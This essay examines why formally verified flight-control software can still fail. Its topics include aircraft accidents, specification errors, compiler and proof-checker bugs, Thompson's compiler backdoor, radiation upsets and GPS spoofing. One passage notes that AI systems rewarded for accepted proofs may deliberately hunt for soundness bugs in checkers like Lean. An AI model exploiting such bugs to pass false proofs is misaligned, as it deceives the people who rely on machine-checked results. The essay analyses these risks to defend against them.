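The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System). It moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too high. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a false high reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the crews lost control and crashed, killing 346 people.

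Prokop's NASA study *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* describes the MCAS fault as an "unanticipated software response to faulty sensor input" and lists it among the incidents that extra code could have prevented. The requirements did not fully specify what MCAS should do when its sensor was wrong.

A proof that MCAS pushes the nose down when the measured angle is too high would not have revealed the gap in the specification. Engineers could instead have required that no single false reading make MCAS move the stabiliser further than the pilots could counteract. A model checker that let the sensor report any value could then have produced a counterexample: the reading jumps, MCAS pushes the nose down, the pilot corrects it, and MCAS pushes it down again. The technology for finding this sequence is old, but it works only if someone writes the requirement.

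Prokop also classifies the 737 MAX as an "unknown-unknown", something the developers could not have discovered with reasonable effort, although she calls this category highly subjective. It is difficult to agree with her, because sensors fail regularly, Airbus software has special modes for when they do, and the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic exists to make manufacturers consider such cases.

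### How often requirements are at fault

Famous accidents are weak evidence of how common these errors are. Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory made a more systematic study of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, in her 1993 paper *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. According to Prokop's 2017 summary, she examined 87 safety-related software errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, and found that such errors arose most commonly from requirements.

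Engineers found these 209 errors during integration and system testing. Programmers normally test their own modules before that stage, so they had probably already fixed many coding mistakes. Lutz's result therefore overstates the share of requirements errors among all the mistakes people make. But it's a reasonable guide to what would remain after a proof, since a proof also removes coding mistakes but doesn't correct the requirements.

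Prokop collected 55 failures that occurred in operation or flight testing between 1962 and 2023, mostly in aerospace. She judged that 40 per cent involved missing code, a category that includes missing requirements. She classed ten of the 55, or 18 per cent, as traditional programming errors in her table, but gave the figure as 16 per cent in her abstract. None of the 55 failures came from a compiler, programming language or operating system.

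These percentages depend heavily on who classifies the incidents. Prokop lists Ariane 5 as a programming error with no missing code, while the Inquiry Board blamed "specification and design errors". More than half of the incidents she lists involved spacecraft, and only eight involved aircraft. It's unclear whether better requirements would have prevented all the cases of missing code. In 2007, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop doubts that anyone would have written a requirement about the date line in advance and suggests that realistic testing was more likely to find the fault.

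Still, the evidence is mostly consistent. Rushby says wrong requirements seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers keep discovering requirements after a complicated system is in use. If so, a specification that was complete at the time of the proof may later become incomplete.

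### Ways to check a specification

No proof can show that a specification is right, so engineers look for errors in it. This is worth doing even for specifications that experts have written carefully. Rushby reports that when researchers used tools to analyse a number of specifications in Z, a formal notation, most had flaws. Some of the specifications were from significant industrial projects. He adds that others have found errors in his own specifications, but that none invalidated the theorems he had claimed.

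Rushby recommends testing a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it if it is right. For the Warsaw accident, such a statement might have been "if the pilot has selected reverse thrust and a main wheel has been on the runway for two seconds, the reversers deploy". This doesn't follow from the A320's conditions, and a tool would have returned the counterexample of a landing on one wheel, which is what happened. The method is powerful, but someone has to think of the right statement to test.

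Trying to prove that a program meets its specification can reveal contradictions in the specification. Suppose an engineer adds the airspeed limit to the elevator specification but forgets to remove "y equals u whenever u is between -25 and 25". At 300 knots with u at 20, one clause requires y to be 20 and the other requires it to be at most 6.25. No program can satisfy both, so the proof will fail and the engineer will notice.

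Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous because they make every proof succeed. A simple defence is to find one case that satisfies all the assumptions together, such as u = 3 and v = 200. Rushby notes that some proof assistants favour a style of definition that cannot produce contradictions, but this style doesn't suit assumptions about the outside world. Consistent assumptions can also still be wrong, as with a limit of 52 degrees.

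**Change the program.** Engineers can deliberately introduce faults into a program and see whether it still passes the proof. If a harmful change passes, the specification is too weak. Here are four changes to the original limiter:

| Change to the limiter | Range only | Range, and y = u inside it | Exact output for every u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return 0 when u is above 25 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
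| Return -u in place of u | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Leave out the check for u below -25 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Test for u ≥ 25 in place of u > 25 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The first two rows expose gaps in the weaker specifications. The last change is harmless because the limiter returns 25 either way when u is 25, so someone has to decide which of the changes that pass matter. This technique is easy to automate and good at finding weak specifications, but it can't find a wrong requirement. For example, the specification in the right-hand column rejects every harmful change in the table but still allows 25 degrees at 300 knots.

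Some specifications are precise enough for a computer to execute, so engineers can look for mistakes by running them. Rushby says that much of the language of PVS, a proof assistant, runs about as fast as an ordinary functional programming language. Engineers could connect an executable specification to a flight simulator and let pilots fly it before anyone writes the final code. Pilots are likely to notice a control that feels wrong, and they can try things the engineers didn't expect. They won't notice an overloaded tail unless the simulator calculates the load. A simulation also covers only the situations people try.

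**Look for missing requirements.** The checks above all start from a specification that somebody has already written. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find what it leaves out. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram showing which people and computers control what, and what information each receives. Then they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. For the spoilers, the answers might include:

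| Question about the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Could leaving it out cause harm? | The aircraft is on one main wheel and the spoilers stay down |
| Could giving it cause harm? | The spoilers rise in flight |
| Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The spoilers rise nine seconds after touchdown |
| Could it stop too soon or last too long? | The spoilers stay up while the crew applies power to take off again |

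For each answer, the analysts look for causes, such as a misleading sensor, and write a requirement to prevent it. Analysts asking the same questions about MCAS would have asked what happens if it pushes the nose down because of a false reading.

Finding such cases looks easier after the accidents than it would have been before them. An analyst in the 1980s would have had to imagine an A320 rolling on one wheel for nine seconds. STPA prompts people to look for these cases, but it can't show that they have found them all. It may also produce requirements that conflict. The spoilers must rise promptly on the ground and never in the air, but the software may not always be able to determine from the available sensors whether the aircraft has landed. Engineers then have to decide which mistake is worse, or give the pilot an override.

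Atherton (2005) says that engine-control projects continue to find many design and requirements errors, even though the industry's safety record is generally good. The finding appears in *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability of Highly Integrated Aero Engine Control Systems*, a thesis that Leveson supervised.

Rushby also defends formal verification more generally. He expects engineers to use it mainly on small, simple programs that monitor or back up more complicated ones, and to take the requirements for these directly from the safety case. An error in the safety case would call the whole aircraft's certification into question, however engineers had checked the code. He is right that wrong requirements undermine other methods as well as proofs. But the requirements for a small program can also be wrong, as was the A320's one-sentence condition for reverse thrust.

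### Specifying only that the aircraft does not crash

If detailed requirements are so error-prone, it's tempting to replace them with the one that matters most: the aircraft does not crash. To prove this, engineers would need a model of the whole flight. Let x be the state of the aircraft, including its position, speed and attitude. Let y stand for the software's commands and w for everything else that affects the flight, such as wind, equipment failures and the pilots' actions. The model gives the rate at which x changes:

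> dx/dt = f(x, y, w)

The specification requires x to stay in a set of safe states S at all times, for every w in some set W. Engineers must choose S, f and W, and each choice can be wrong.

S has to allow the aircraft to touch the ground when it lands but not when it crashes. A limit on impact speed at touchdown is not enough to separate the two, because the Warsaw landing was very gentle and would have met it. "Does not crash" is also a weak specification, because a program that never lets the aircraft leave the gate satisfies it. S must also require the aircraft to get somewhere.

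The function f has to describe aerodynamics, structures, engines and tyres accurately. Prokop's list includes a launch in 2001 that failed because of inaccurate analytical models, and the 1965 Gemini 3 spacecraft, which landed 84 kilometres short after engineers misjudged its lift. Even braking is difficult to predict. The Warsaw commission calculated from figures in the A320's manual that the average deceleration could be from 0.17 to 0.37 g, depending on the table and the depth of water on the runway. The aircraft decelerated at 0.27 g early in the braking and only 0.14 g near the end.

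If W includes every conceivable wind, no program can meet the specification, because a strong enough downdraught will bring down any aircraft. If engineers leave out the worst winds, they are assuming that the aircraft won't meet them, and that assumption may turn out to be false, as the one about Ariane's horizontal bias did. The model also needs a map. The commission noted that Poland's official aeronautical guide didn't mention the embankment at the end of the Warsaw runway, so a model built from the official data would have left out the obstacle that the aircraft hit.

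In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes this objection to proposals for using a model of the physical world to prove AI systems safe. He argues that this only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality, and he would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Moving the problem can still be useful, at least on a small scale. Suppose the force on the tail is k × y × v², where k is a constant that engineers measure, and the tail can withstand the force from 25 degrees at 150 knots. Above 150 knots the revised limiter keeps the size of y at or below 25 × (150 / v)². Multiplying both sides by k × v² gives:

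> k × |y| × v² ≤ k × 25 × 150²

So the force never exceeds what the tail can take. This also holds below 150 knots, because neither y nor v is above its value in the limiting case. The proof covers the tail as well as the program, and it would have failed for the original limiter at 300 knots. It depends on an accurate airspeed reading and on the formula for the force, which engineers can check in wind tunnel and flight tests without looking at the software.

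## What every proof takes on trust: compilers, processors and proof checkers

Even if the limiter has the right specification and a valid proof, the elevator could still move to the wrong angle. The proof is about source code, but the aircraft runs a compiled binary on a particular processor, alongside an operating system and other programs. Engineers also rely on a proof checker that runs on an ordinary office computer. All of these belong to the trusted base unless someone proves them correct.

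| Layer | What a proof about source code takes for granted | How the limiter could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Language semantics | The proof tool and the compiler give each line of C the same meaning | They disagree about what happens when a sum overflows |
| Compiler | The binary does what the source code means | The binary treats -10 as a large positive number and returns 25 |
| Linker | It joins the limiter correctly to the rest of the program | The program jumps to the wrong address and skips the limiter |
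| Operating system | It runs the program on time and protects its memory | Another program overwrites y |
| Processor | Every instruction does what the manual describes | A comparison gives the wrong result |
| Memory | y keeps its value | One bit flips and 1 becomes 17 |
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | It accepts a false proof that a faulty limiter is correct |

The first row is the least obvious. The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, and a compiler may then produce any instructions. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, including adding 1 to the largest signed integer. It reports that several well-known compilers treated "x + 1 > x" as true for every x, although they calculated the largest integer plus 1 as a negative number. If a programmer uses that comparison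 to detect an overflow, a proof tool that models integers as wrapping round would show that the check works, but the compiler could remove it. Airbus's proofs that a program has no run-time errors remove most of this risk, because a compiler has this freedom only when the program does something undefined.

### seL4's published assumptions

The developers of seL4, the kernel that isolated the camera software on the Little Bird helicopter, publish a list of what their proofs rely on. In shortened form, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* contains these items:

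- The kernel's assembly code is correct. On ARM processors this is about 340 lines, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, starts the kernel correctly.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations.
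- No device writes directly to memory, or any device that does so behaves properly.
- Secrets leak only through channels that the model includes. The developers know this is false, because the model leaves out timing. It affects only the proof of confidentiality.
- The axioms of the logic are consistent, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked this proof correctly.

The developers also acknowledge that one part of the proof is weaker. They worked out by hand the conditions under which the kernel's own use of virtual memory is safe, and the proof assistant can't check whether they missed any.

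A list like this gives engineers specific things to check. The assumption about operating conditions, for example, becomes a requirement for cooling and electrical power. The assumption about devices matters for a camera card that copies pictures straight into memory, because a faulty card or driver could overwrite the kernel despite the isolation theorem. The developers therefore require formal verification of drivers for such devices. They think the assumptions about hardware and low-level code are much more likely to cause problems than those about logic and Isabelle.

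### Compiler bugs

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The generated programs avoid undefined behaviour, so each has only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the binaries and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, they suspected the compiler that produced it.

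"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong binaries for others. For example, the version of GCC in one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison incorrectly, so that 1 was treated as greater than 255. The 255 was in an unsigned eight-bit variable and has the same bits as -1 in a signed one, so the compiler had probably treated it as -1.

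The researchers also tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program does. The proof didn't cover the whole compiler. By 2010 they had found three bugs in the front end, which reads the source code, and three in the back end, which produces the instructions. They had found none in the verified middle end. The blog post *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes their conclusion that CompCert had none of the middle-end bugs they found in all other compilers.

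This is strong evidence for compiler proofs, but Csmith generated no floating-point arithmetic, which control software uses constantly. Yang and colleagues also warn that programmers meet compiler bugs more often when they use unusual options or generate code automatically, since compiler makers mostly test typical programs. Dassault's flight control code is generated automatically. Manufacturers can check the compiler's output separately, as Airbus does.

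### Faults at the edge of verified programs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified programs that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 |
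| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They note that such bugs are common in unverified systems of the same kind, even after years of use.

One of the connecting pieces was written on the assumption that a client's request would always arrive whole, so the server crashed if it read from the network when only part of a request had arrived. A flight control program could have the same bug in how it reads messages from the sidestick, and no proof about the limiter would reveal it. Two of the bugs in the verification tools were in a way worse, because they could make the tools report that incorrect programs were correct.

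The faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, short enough for engineers to test thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Their study covers only three research prototypes and excludes faults in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the proof tools. It is a good guide to where to test first, but it doesn't estimate how often the excluded layers fail.

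A more recent case concerns lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a set of slides by Lean's chief architect, describes the code as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. (By itself this is a weak specification, since two functions that leave the data unchanged also satisfy it.)

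The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip in April 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation to hide the proofs from a Claude agent, then asked it to find faults. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on altered inputs over about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

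The first bug was in the archive parser, a part of lean-zip that had no theorems. The parser read a size from the file's header and requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file could therefore make the program run out of memory and crash.

The second was in Lean's runtime, a C++ library that compiled Lean programs need. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, including 24 for its own records. If n is the largest 64-bit integer, the sum wraps round:

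> 24 + (2⁶⁴ - 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

The program then tried to read up to 2⁶⁴ - 1 bytes into a 23-byte buffer, so data from the file could overwrite other memory. All versions of Lean 4 had this bug. The theorems about compression were still true, but they were about functions in Lean's logic, and anyone who runs those functions also has to trust the runtime.

### Proving facts about the binary

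Engineers can avoid trusting the compiler by proving that the binary itself has the property. For whole-number angles, the limiter might compile to these instructions on RISC-V, an open processor architecture. Register a0 holds the command u at the start and the result at the end.

```
limit:  li   a1, 25          put 25 in a1
        blt  a1, a0, done    if 25 < u, go to done
        li   a1, -25         put -25 in a1
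        blt  a0, a1, done    if u < -25, go to done
        mv   a1, a0          copy u to a1
done:   mv   a0, a1          copy a1 to the result
        ret                  return
```

The processor model defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory. Following the instructions through the model gives the same three cases as the source-code proof, but this proof doesn't depend on the meaning of C or on the compiler.

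Suppose the compiler had made a mistake like GCC's and used "bltu", which treats both numbers as unsigned, for the first comparison. On a 32-bit processor, -10 would then count as 4,294,967,286, so the binary would return 25 for a command of -10. A proof about the source code would still succeed, but the proof about the binary would fail.

For some processors, seL4's developers use an automatic tool to prove that the compiled kernel matches its C code, so they don't have to trust the compiler or linker. They acknowledge that two of the programs used in this proof give less assurance than Isabelle.

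Keles (2026) notes another advantage in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. One processor model can serve programs written in different languages, because they compile to the same instructions. Anthropic and the company Theorem have also used the method. But Keles considers the remaining trusted base "still huge", because people have to check the description of the machine and often that of an operating system.

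Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that students use. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 instructions. Their theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel and the initial disk, so the proof doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. A compiler bug that made the theorem false would appear in those bytes, and the proof would fail.

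The xv6 proof also covers several things that seL4's developers assume:

| Part of the system | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Outside the trusted base on some processors | Outside the trusted base |
| Assembly and boot code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Managing caches and address translation | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Assumed absent or well behaved | Proof covers the kernel's use of a modelled disk controller |
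| No leaks of data between programs | Proved, except for channels outside the model | Not proved |
| Match between the processor and its model | Assumed | Assumed |

In return, the trusted base contains a much more detailed model of the machine. It includes the official RISC-V description, written in Sail, and the researchers' own models of memory and devices. During the project they found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official description. The theorem also assumes limits on how the processor reorders memory reads and writes, so it doesn't apply to a chip that reorders them more freely.

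The theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. A computer that printed nothing would also meet this requirement. The researchers ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does respond, but they haven't proved that it always will. The lack of such a proof would be serious in flight control, where a late elevator command can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

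The project took 102 days. AI agents did much of the work on the 1.6 million lines of proof, while the researchers designed the overall plan and the main specifications. They didn't need to read the proofs, because Rocq checked them.

Proofs can't show that a real processor matches its model, but tests can expose some differences. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a virtual processor whose developers announced Lean proofs that 62 kinds of instruction follow the Sail description. One of these instructions should add two numbers to find the address of the next instruction, then set the last bit to zero, but the virtual processor skipped the second step. The theorem was still true because it assumed that the sum was divisible by four, which means the last bit is already zero. According to a comment in the proof, someone could prove this assumption later.

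A standard set of RISC-V test programs exposed the fault, which the developers' proof about this instruction had not revealed. Gunton expects little practical harm, since compilers almost never produce such an address.

### Thompson's compiler attack

A compiler can also produce a wrong binary because someone has sabotaged it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a back door in the program that checks passwords, but the attack would work on the limiter too:

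1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that it recognises the limiter and leaves out the lower limit.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs the binary and restores the original source code.

The source code of both the limiter and the compiler is now clean. But anyone who builds a new compiler with the installed one gets another sabotaged compiler, and anyone who compiles the limiter with it gets a limiter with no lower limit. Reading the source code or proving it correct won't reveal the problem. A proof about the limiter's binary would fail, unless the attacker had also sabotaged the programs that read the binary and check the proof, which are themselves compiled.

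David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack called diverse double-compiling, which he set out in his 2009 dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It needs the source code of the suspect compiler and a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. Call the result B.
2. Compile the same source code again, this time with B. Call the result C.
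3. Compare C with the suspect compiler's binary, bit by bit.

B's bytes will differ from those of the suspect binary because the two compilers choose different instructions. But B should do what the source code describes, so it should translate that source code exactly as a clean version of the suspect compiler would. If the suspect compiler is clean and was built from its own source code, C will match it. If the suspect compiler carries Thompson's attack, C will lack the extra code and the two will not match.

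The unrelated compiler can have other flaws, but it mustn't contain the same attack. Compilation also has to be repeatable, so that the same source code always gives the same bytes. The test can't find a back door that is visible in the source code, and it can miss ordinary compiler bugs.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

A proof checker has a soundness bug if it can accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof, like a set of contradictory assumptions, is enough to derive any other statement.

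On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced in Lean with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Nobody has proved or disproved it. Lean accepted Kumar's proof even though it was invalid.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by the forum user skybrian, quotes the developers' explanation. When a data type contains itself inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list, Lean's kernel rewrites the definition in a simpler form. If the surrounding type had a parameter that its contents never used, this step removed the parameter before the kernel had checked it. An invalid expression there could then lead to a proof of anything. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to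 a short proof of "false" and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

Kumar's proof had also passed a recent version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in another programming language. That version did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developer had fixed a week before the Lean report. The proof used an expression that the official kernel never checked and the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

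This was not Lean's only soundness bug. The release notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding another a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list at least five, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a short false proof that relied on a faulty function for cutting up text, outside the kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

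These proofs were demonstrations, and none is known to have led to faulty software in an aircraft. People who write proofs in good faith are unlikely to hit such bugs. The Collatz bug required metaprogramming, in which a Lean program builds a definition and sends it directly to the kernel, bypassing the ordinary checks that would have caught the invalid expression. But AI systems can search for these bugs on purpose, and training that rewards them for every accepted proof encourages such searches. A checker treats human and machine-written proofs alike, which is reassuring only if it can withstand such a search.

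In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a formal methods researcher and a Lean programmer bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated proof of an apparently significant result will contain a flaw that experts take at least 48 hours to notice. The researcher bets that this will happen. The programmer expects to win because exploits tend to leave traces. For example, Lean reports an error if someone writes the invalid Collatz definition as ordinary source code.

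The main defence is a small kernel, which gives people less code to check. A second checker also helps, since a false proof can then pass only if both checkers have bugs that allow it. But the checkers have to be independent. The checker Lean4Lean also had the Collatz bug, because its developers had copied that part of the official kernel's design. This is a common-cause failure, whereas nanoda had a separate bug.

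Developers can also try to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) gives this as a reason for writing a Lean kernel in Lean itself. The work is unfinished, and the nested types behind the Collatz bug are among the last parts left to formalise. A public collection of test proofs also helps to find mistakes. One entry, Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, uses a wrong rule for the natural numbers to prove "false", and nanoda accepted it until its developer fixed the fault.

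A valid proof is no use if it proves a different statement from the one engineers care about. Lean lets programmers redefine its notation, so a file might display "-25 ≤ y ≤ 25" while Lean translates the text into a different statement that is easy to prove. A tool called comparator guards against this. Engineers write the theorem they want in a trusted file. Comparator runs the untrusted proof in isolation, exports the result as plain data that can't execute code, and compares the proved theorem with the trusted one.

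Comparator depends on the proof checker it uses. According to Lean's 2026 release notes for version 4.32.2, the Collatz bug could be exploited even with comparator, so the developers advise anyone who might receive malicious proofs to run an up-to-date nanoda as well. The trusted file must also be correct, because comparator can't detect mistakes in it.

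## Harm from outside the verified model

Suppose the specification is right and every layer from the compiler to the proof checker works. An aircraft can still crash because of something the proof doesn't describe. The argument runs:

1. A proof covers only the behaviours of its model.
2. An aircraft's safety also depends on sensors, hardware, loaded data, maintenance, pilots, air traffic control and other aircraft, which the model leaves out or describes only in part.
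3. AI can affect the aircraft through these, either by mistake or on purpose.
4. So proving all the code on an aircraft correct doesn't rule out a crash caused by AI.

It follows that a crash remains possible after verification, but this is a modest conclusion because the same is true after any amount of testing. The more important questions are how much engineers can include in the model and how easily AI can affect what they leave out.

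### The limiter with a false airspeed

Premise 1 is true by definition, but it implies less than it may seem to. A model can cover what the sidestick and the pilot do without describing either. If engineers let an input take any value, they don't need to trust its source. The proof for the original elevator limiter, for example, covers every command, however wrong or malicious.

This works because the original property is only about the limiter's output. The revised limiter is supposed to protect the tail, and the force on the tail depends on the true airspeed v, while the limiter knows only the measured airspeed m. Above 150 knots it allows 25 × (150 / m)² degrees, so the greatest force it permits is:

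> k × 25 × (150 / m)² × v² = (k × 25 × 150²) × (v / m)²

The first bracket on the right is the force the tail is designed to take. The permitted force is therefore (v / m)² times the design force. At a true airspeed of 300 knots:

| Measured airspeed (knots) | Elevator limit (degrees) | Permitted force, as a multiple of the design force |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.25 | 1 |
| 270 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| 245 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
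| 200 | 14.1 | 2.25 |
| 150 | 25 | 4 |

Suppose the tail breaks only at 1.5 times the design force, a common margin for aircraft structures. It then survives if the measured airspeed m is at least v / √1.5, or about 82 per cent of the true airspeed v. The assumption that the airspeed is correct can therefore be weakened to the assumption that it reads no more than 18 per cent low, which an instrument maker can test. But this uses up a margin that engineers also need for gusts and worn parts.

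They could avoid trusting the sensor by letting m take any value. The limiter would then always have to use a limit that is safe at the aircraft's highest speed. If that speed is 350 knots, the limit is 25 × (150 / 350)², or 4.6 degrees. The proof would no longer depend on the airspeed, but the pilot might not have enough elevator movement to land.

Airliners therefore carry several sensors and compare their readings, but this doesn't always work. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of the aircraft's three air-data units was producing false spikes in its angle-of-attack readings, according to *Single Event Upset*, an analysis by SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart got past the software's checks, and the flight control computers pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were stalling.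 Australian investigators blamed the combination of the faulty unit and a limitation in the software's design.

As with MCAS, engineers could have covered this case if someone had written the right requirement. Here, the requirement would have been that no sequence of values from a single unit may cause a dangerous pitch-down. So whether a sensor lies outside the model depends on what engineers choose to prove.

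### The A320 recall

The JetBlue A320 that pitched down on 30 October 2025 probably suffered a hardware fault. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators (BEA), adds that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably happened while one elevator aileron computer was taking over from another.

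Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) said publicly that it suspected solar radiation. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 jets might need the fix. In this kind of fault, which engineers call a single event upset, a high-energy particle passes through a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse.

The evidence for an upset is indirect. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real flight computers and hydraulic parts, and ruled out all the others. SIDC doubts that the Sun was responsible, because no solar proton storm was in progress that day, and thinks a cosmic ray is more likely. Official documents are worded more cautiously. The preliminary US report mentions a "concern" with the design of the computer's software as a possible contributing factor, and the investigation was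 still open in May 2026. EASA's directive of July 2026 doesn't mention radiation.

*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how airlines could fix a radiation problem by changing software. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, says that airliners typically use memory that corrects its own errors, but this doesn't protect data inside the processor. The main defence is to have three channels make the same calculation and vote on the result. Software can add another layer of protection. When Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear, his team kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it.

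He suspects that the new A320 software added a function that the other channels didn't cross-check and that had too little protection of this kind. He says this is a guess.

The same defence would work for the limiter. Suppose it stores y = 25 three times as the eight bits 00011001. If a particle flips the first bit of one copy, that copy becomes 10011001, or -103 as a signed number. The program compares the copies and uses the value that two of them share, which is still 25.

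Engineers can prove that this works if they use a model in which any one bit of any one copy may flip at any moment. Whichever copy the flip hits, the other two still agree, so the vote returns y. This theorem covers the cosmic ray that the source-code proof assumed would not strike. It still assumes that particles never corrupt two copies between votes and that the result stays intact on its way from the vote to the actuator.

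The first assumption is less safe during a solar storm. SIDC reports that during a storm on 11 November 2025, balloon-borne sensors measured nearly ten times the usual radiation at airliner altitudes. If upsets increase in proportion, each copy is about ten times as likely to be hit, and two copies are about a hundred times as likely to both be hit in the same interval.

The remedy was cheap, with the FAA estimating three hours of labour for each aircraft, but it depended on people fitting the right computer and keeping accurate records. In EASA's directive, the part number of one affected version, 3945129118, differs only in the last digit from that of its approved replacement, 3945129117. If a mechanic fits the affected version, a proof about the replacement does not protect the passengers.

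### Missing engine data at Seville

On 9 May 2015, an Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on its first flight, killing four of the six people on board. Public accounts come mainly from Airbus and the press, so the details are less certain than for Warsaw or Ariane 5. By those accounts, workers installing engine software had accidentally erased calibration data for three of the four engines. The engine computers needed this data to calculate torque, the twisting force on the propeller shaft, from sensor readings. After take-off, the three engines stopped responding normally to the throttles.

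A simple version of the calculation might be T = a × s + b, where s is the sensor reading, a and b are the calibration values for that engine, and T is the torque. Engineers could prove that the software computes T correctly and controls the engine properly for every a and b in the permitted range, but they would have to assume that someone had loaded a and b. The proven software could still fail on an A400M where nobody had loaded them.

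The press also reported that the computers had restricted the engines by design, because their readings no longer made sense. That response is reasonable when one engine fails on a four-engine aircraft, but disastrous when the same installation error has affected three. Ariane's shutdown rule was disastrous for a similar reason, because both units ran the same faulty program.

This kind of failure is also easy to prevent once someone knows about it. The software can block an engine from starting unless its calibration data are present and plausible, and engineers can prove that it always does so. They could do the same for missing navigation charts or incorrect weights. But each check covers only a data problem that somebody has thought of.

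### False satellite signals

Unlike the previous cases, satellite-navigation spoofing is a deliberate attempt to cause harm. A receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites and multiplies each time by the speed of light to get a distance. Civil GPS signals follow a published format and carry no secret code, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate them. Delaying a signal by one millionth of a second adds about 300 metres to the measured distance. An attacker can make the receiver calculate almost any position by choosing a different delay for each imitated satellite.

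Airline crews have regularly reported GPS spoofing since 2023, especially near war zones, and both the FAA and EASA have warned about it. Spoofing can show false positions on the cockpit map, set clocks to the wrong time and trigger terrain warnings when the aircraft is high above the ground. Crews who hear enough false warnings may start to ignore them, and could then ignore a real one.

A proof that the receiver calculates the position implied by its signals still holds during such an attack. Digital signatures would let the receiver reject forged messages, and engineers could prove that it does so. But the calculated position also depends on when each message arrives, so an attacker could still mislead the receiver by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them slightly later, with valid signatures.

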